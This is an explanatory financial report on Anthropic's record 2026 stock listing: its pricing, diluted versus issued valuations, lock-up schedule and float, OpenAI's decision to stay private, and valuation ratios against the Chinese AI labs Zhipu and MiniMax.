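Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, still gave the original plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic raised both the number of shares and the price. The final terms were 980 million shares at $83 each, according to a statement from Anthropic (2026). Existing shareholders sold 24 million of the shares and Anthropic sold the rest.

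The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX's initial $75 billion in June, making it the largest stock market listing ever. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) repeats a BBC description of Anthropic as the first purely AI-focused company to offer shares to the public, although Zhipu and MiniMax had done so ten months earlier.

The underwriters then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale, according to the closing announcement from Anthropic (2026). Most of these companies supply chips or computing power to AI companies, and Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone, so some of their money will return to them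 as sales. Suppliers may therefore accept a higher price than ordinary investors would, but these companies paid the same $83 a share as everyone else, and the public offering was more than three times as large.

Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion from the two sales before fees, about 3.5 times the combined market capitalisation of Zhipu and MiniMax at their October lows.

The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Zhipu had gained 13% on its first day and MiniMax 109%. On the day of Anthropic's debut, US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the shares were down more than 10% the next morning. They closed that day at $88.30, 21% below the previous day's opening price.

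The shares recovered quickly. On 27 November they gained 10.98%, their best day so far, while the Nasdaq Composite index rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Moadel's *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026) reports that by 2 December they had risen 34% in a week. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) gives a price of $112.71 that morning, which implies about $84 a week earlier, barely above the offer price.

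On 4 December the shares reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within twenty minutes of the opening, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. That was 5.45% below the previous close, which works out to about $121. The drop ended a seven-day run of gains.

### Two values for one company

The widely reported first-day value of $1.75 trillion includes shares Anthropic had not yet issued. Its employees hold options and restricted stock units, which can become shares later, and its noteholders can exchange their notes for shares. Counting these along with the issued shares gives a "fully diluted" total of about 18 billion. Anthropic had issued about 13.4 billion shares after the offering, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* had pointed out this difference before the listing,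 when the top of the planned price range valued the company at $1.02 trillion on issued shares or about $1.4 trillion fully diluted.

| | Share price | Value, issued shares | Value, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| Opening, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
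| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | $1.18 trillion | $1.59 trillion |
| Close, 3 December | about $121 | $1.62 trillion | $2.18 trillion |
| Morning of 4 December | $114.44 | $1.53 trillion | $2.06 trillion |

The fully diluted figure is useful to someone buying Anthropic's shares, because the options will eventually give other people a claim on the same profits. But the market capitalisations of Zhipu and MiniMax count only issued shares, so using Anthropic's issued shares gives a fairer comparison.

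The fully diluted share count is probably better for comparing Anthropic with its own past, since funding rounds usually value a company that way. On that basis, Anthropic's value rose about 2.3-fold, from $965 billion in May to $2.18 trillion on 3 December. Annualised revenue grew 1.7-fold between May and October. The rest of the increase came from investors paying a higher multiple of annualised revenue, 27 instead of 21.

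Earlier comparisons with Anthropic's funding rounds therefore probably also understated the Chinese labs' relative value. If options and notes made up the same proportion of Anthropic's value in May as in November, its issued shares were worth about $716 billion in May, and Zhipu's peak value in June was 19% of Anthropic's rather than 14%.

### How much of Anthropic could trade

The 980 million shares in the original offering were 5.4% of the fully diluted total, which is why people often say Anthropic sold about 5% of itself. With the underwriters' extra shares, the public offering was 8.4% of the issued shares. Employees, former employees and directors other than the founders could also sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, which raised the possible float to 10.8%. Zhipu's float was 2.7% when it listed, and MiniMax's was about 5%.

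Anthropic's lock-ups end in many small steps. MarketWatch set out the schedule:

| Date | Shares released, at most | Total that could trade | Percentage of issued shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million | 1.44 billion | 10.8% |
| 15 December | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13.1% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15.3% |
| 19 January | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 18.0% |
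| 2 February | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 20.6% |
| Second full trading day after 2026 results | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion | 33% |

More shares follow over the rest of the year, roughly every two weeks after each set of quarterly results. MiniMax's float had jumped from about 5% to 52% in one day in July. Anthropic's schedule should make a sudden collapse less likely because buyers have time to absorb each release, though they will face new supply for most of 2027.

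Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, thought this supply could push the price down even if the business did well. Anthropic's small float may have raised its price, as small floats probably did for the Chinese labs in Hong Kong. Under the same arbitrary assumptions that gave a 32% fall for MiniMax in July, increasing Anthropic's float from 10.8% to 33% would lower its price by about 16%. That would raise each Chinese lab's value ratio by about a fifth, from 2% to 2.4%, for example.

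Three facts suggest a smaller effect. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, about three-quarters of the number in the offering. At the 3 December close, the tradable shares were worth about $174 billion, far too much for a few enthusiasts to hold. Anthropic also joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, on 21 December, six days after the first December release, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares.

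### OpenAI stays private

OpenAI chose to wait. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He later said that OpenAI was adjusting to more capable models and the extra safety work they required, and did not want to do so under the pressures of a new listing. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, according to Stan.

OpenAI last completed a funding round in March, raising $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. In September, investors suggested a new round at about $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, as Dina reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). By the end of the month, it was seeking at least $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion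 value* (2026).

Those talks were at an early stage, and there appears to have been no public report by 4 December that the round had closed. The latest valuation at which investors are known to have invested is therefore still $852 billion. If completed, the round would value OpenAI at about $1.43 trillion, but the new investors would own only about 2.1% of the company.

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August. At $40 billion, the March valuation is 21 times revenue and the proposed one is 36 times. The 36 is probably too high, because a person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that annualised revenue had grown 70% between July and late September. If July's figure was between $30 billion and $40 billion, September's was between $51 billion and $68 billion, and the proposed valuation was 21 to 28 times revenue.

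OpenAI's March price was more than eight months old by December. Anthropic's value had more than doubled since its last funding round, so OpenAI's may have changed a lot too. Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, which would support a higher price, but he had an interest in saying so while OpenAI was raising money.

### Zhipu and MiniMax after the listing

Anthropic's listing might have drawn money away from the Chinese labs in Hong Kong by giving investors another, far larger pure-play AI lab to buy. But a successful listing could also have helped them by making investors more confident about AI companies in general. Jack Selby, who runs the venture capital firm Copper Sky, had warned that a weak offering could hurt sentiment across the whole AI market, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

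Asian markets fell by up to 4% in early trading on 20 November, the morning after Anthropic's debut. 第一财经 reported that Zhipu and MiniMax were both up more than 20% on the afternoon of 27 November. Anthropic's 10.98% gain that day can't have caused the jump, because New York had not yet opened. But Anthropic's shares had been rising since 24 November, and chip shares rose the same day, so all three labs were probably benefiting from a general recovery in AI shares.

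MiniMax's next rise had a clearer cause, the 3 December release of M4. The model works with text and images and is intended for programming, operating computers, finance and chip design. MiniMax's shares rose 19% on the day of the release while the Hang Seng Index fell 0.56%, and on the morning of 4 December they were up more than 40%, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026). Well over half of MiniMax's shares could trade by then, so this jump didn't depend on a shortage of tradable shares like the one that had helped Zhipu in the spring.

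M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, uses 66 billion of them at a time, and can take in a million tokens at once. It ranked first among open-weight models on several tests of software engineering, web development and training other models. Outside China, MiniMax charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. Its prices in China are slightly lower.

Investors were especially interested in M4's use of Chinese chips. MiniMax adapted the model to run on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890, which could give the company more computing power to serve customers. But MiniMax did not train M4 on Chinese chips, so its next model may still depend on hardware that the US government can restrict. Zhipu had gone further in June by training GLM-5.2 without foreign computing power.

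M4 may also cost less to run than is usual for a model its size. When a model processes a long document, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. These results, called the KV cache, fill up a chip's fastest memory and limit how many customers the chip can serve at once. MiniMax redesigned the part of the model that uses earlier text, which cut the cache for each token to about a quarter. It also moved older parts of the cache to cheaper storage.

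MiniMax reports that M4 can produce 1,589 tokens a second in total on a Huawei chip. A chip that did this nonstop for a year would produce about $155,000 worth of output at the overseas price. Real earnings would be lower, since chips also process input and are sometimes idle, but any increase in speed lets MiniMax earn more from the same hardware. MiniMax's gross margin was only about 18% in the first half of 2026, so running its models more cheaply could raise its profits more than another rise in sales.

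Because M4's weights are open, a company with enough chips can also train it further on its own data. But MiniMax may lose sales to other companies that host the model, as Zhipu did with GLM 5.3 Flash.

### The December value ratios

New York had not yet opened when Hong Kong closed on 4 December, so the matching price for Anthropic is its 3 December close of about $121, or $1.62 trillion for the issued shares. The Hong Kong prices are less exact. 每日经济新闻 reported MiniMax's 40% gain at 10:13 a.m., almost six hours before the close, and 第一财经 also reported the November jumps during trading. Without closing prices, the calculation has to start from the October lows and show how much the results change at higher prices.

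MiniMax's reported gains of 20%, 19% and 40% would together double its share price if they all held and its other daily movements cancelled out. That would take the shares from their October low to about HK$318. A 20% gain would take Zhipu's shares to HK$536. These figures are illustrative, since either share price may have moved a lot on other days.

The multiples below use annualised revenue: $81 billion for Anthropic in October and, in August, $40 billion for OpenAI, $1.6 billion for Zhipu's cloud business and $800 million for MiniMax.

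| | Share price | Market capitalisation | Compared with Anthropic | Compared with OpenAI's March valuation | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, October low | HK$447 | $26.7 billion | 1.6% | 3.1% | 17 |
| Zhipu, 20% higher | HK$536 | $32.0 billion | 2.0% | 3.8% | 20 |
| Zhipu, end of August price | HK$1,195 | $71.3 billion | 4.4% | 8.4% | 45 |
| MiniMax, October low | HK$159.10 | $7.1 billion | 0.4% | 0.8% | 9 |
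| MiniMax, twice as high | HK$318 | $14.2 billion | 0.9% | 1.7% | 18 |

Anthropic's multiple was 20, and OpenAI's was 21 at its March valuation. If OpenAI completed its round at $1.43 trillion, the Chinese labs' ratios to OpenAI would fall by about two-fifths.

Some conclusions hold at any likely share price. Zhipu would have needed a share price of about HK$2,710, 12% above its close on 22 June, to be worth a tenth as much as Anthropic. MiniMax would have needed HK$3,610, 2.7 times its March peak. MiniMax's shares would have had to pass that peak even to return to 4.0% of Anthropic's value, its ratio in January. Zhipu needed only about HK$569 to match its January ratio of 2.1%, so its value relative to Anthropic's may have been much the same as when it listed. All these prices would be about a third higher using Anthropic's fully diluted value, which is closer to the measure used in funding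 rounds.

The ratio of two companies' values equals the ratio of their revenues times the ratio of their value-to-revenue multiples, and these two factors moved differently over the year. Each row compares a Chinese lab with Anthropic, using the closest available measure of recent sales pace.

| | Revenue ratio | Ratio of multiples | Value ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, January | 1.1% | 1.9 | 2.1% |
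| Zhipu, 22 June | at most 1.3% | at least 11 | 14.2% |
| Zhipu, December, at October low | 2.0% | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Zhipu, December, 20% higher | 2.0% | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| MiniMax, January | 0.7% | 5.5 | 4.0% |
| MiniMax, 22 June | 0.5% | 5.2 | 2.6% |
| MiniMax, December, at October low | 1.0% | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| MiniMax, December, twice as high | 1.0% | 0.9 | 0.9% |

Zhipu's sales nearly doubled relative to Anthropic's between January and the autumn, though Anthropic's were also rising quickly. MiniMax's sales also grew relative to Anthropic's. Neither lab's shareholders gained from this, because the premium investors paid for each dollar of the Chinese labs' sales shrank or disappeared.

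The revenue ratios for December are probably a little low, since they compare Chinese sales in August with American sales in October. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion in July, so about $70 billion is a reasonable guess for August. Using that figure would raise the revenue ratio to 2.3% for Zhipu and 1.1% for MiniMax. Any growth in Chinese sales after August would also make the two labs cheaper relative to current revenue than the table shows.

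At equal multiples of revenue, the Chinese labs would still be more expensive relative to gross profit. Anthropic's 3 December price was about 31 times annualised gross profit, using Rhodium's estimate of a 65% gross margin. At its October low, Zhipu traded at about 68 times, using its API margin of 24.6%, and MiniMax at about 50 times. To match Anthropic's multiple, Zhipu's shares would have had to fall to about HK$203, less than half the October low, unless its margin had improved since the summer.

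Daily trading in Anthropic's shares also makes the value ratios much less steady. Between 25 November and 3 December the shares rose from about $84 to $121, adding roughly $500 billion to Anthropic's market capitalisation, more than eighteen times Zhipu's value at the October low. If Zhipu's share price had stayed the same, its value would have fallen from 2.4% of Anthropic's to 1.6%.
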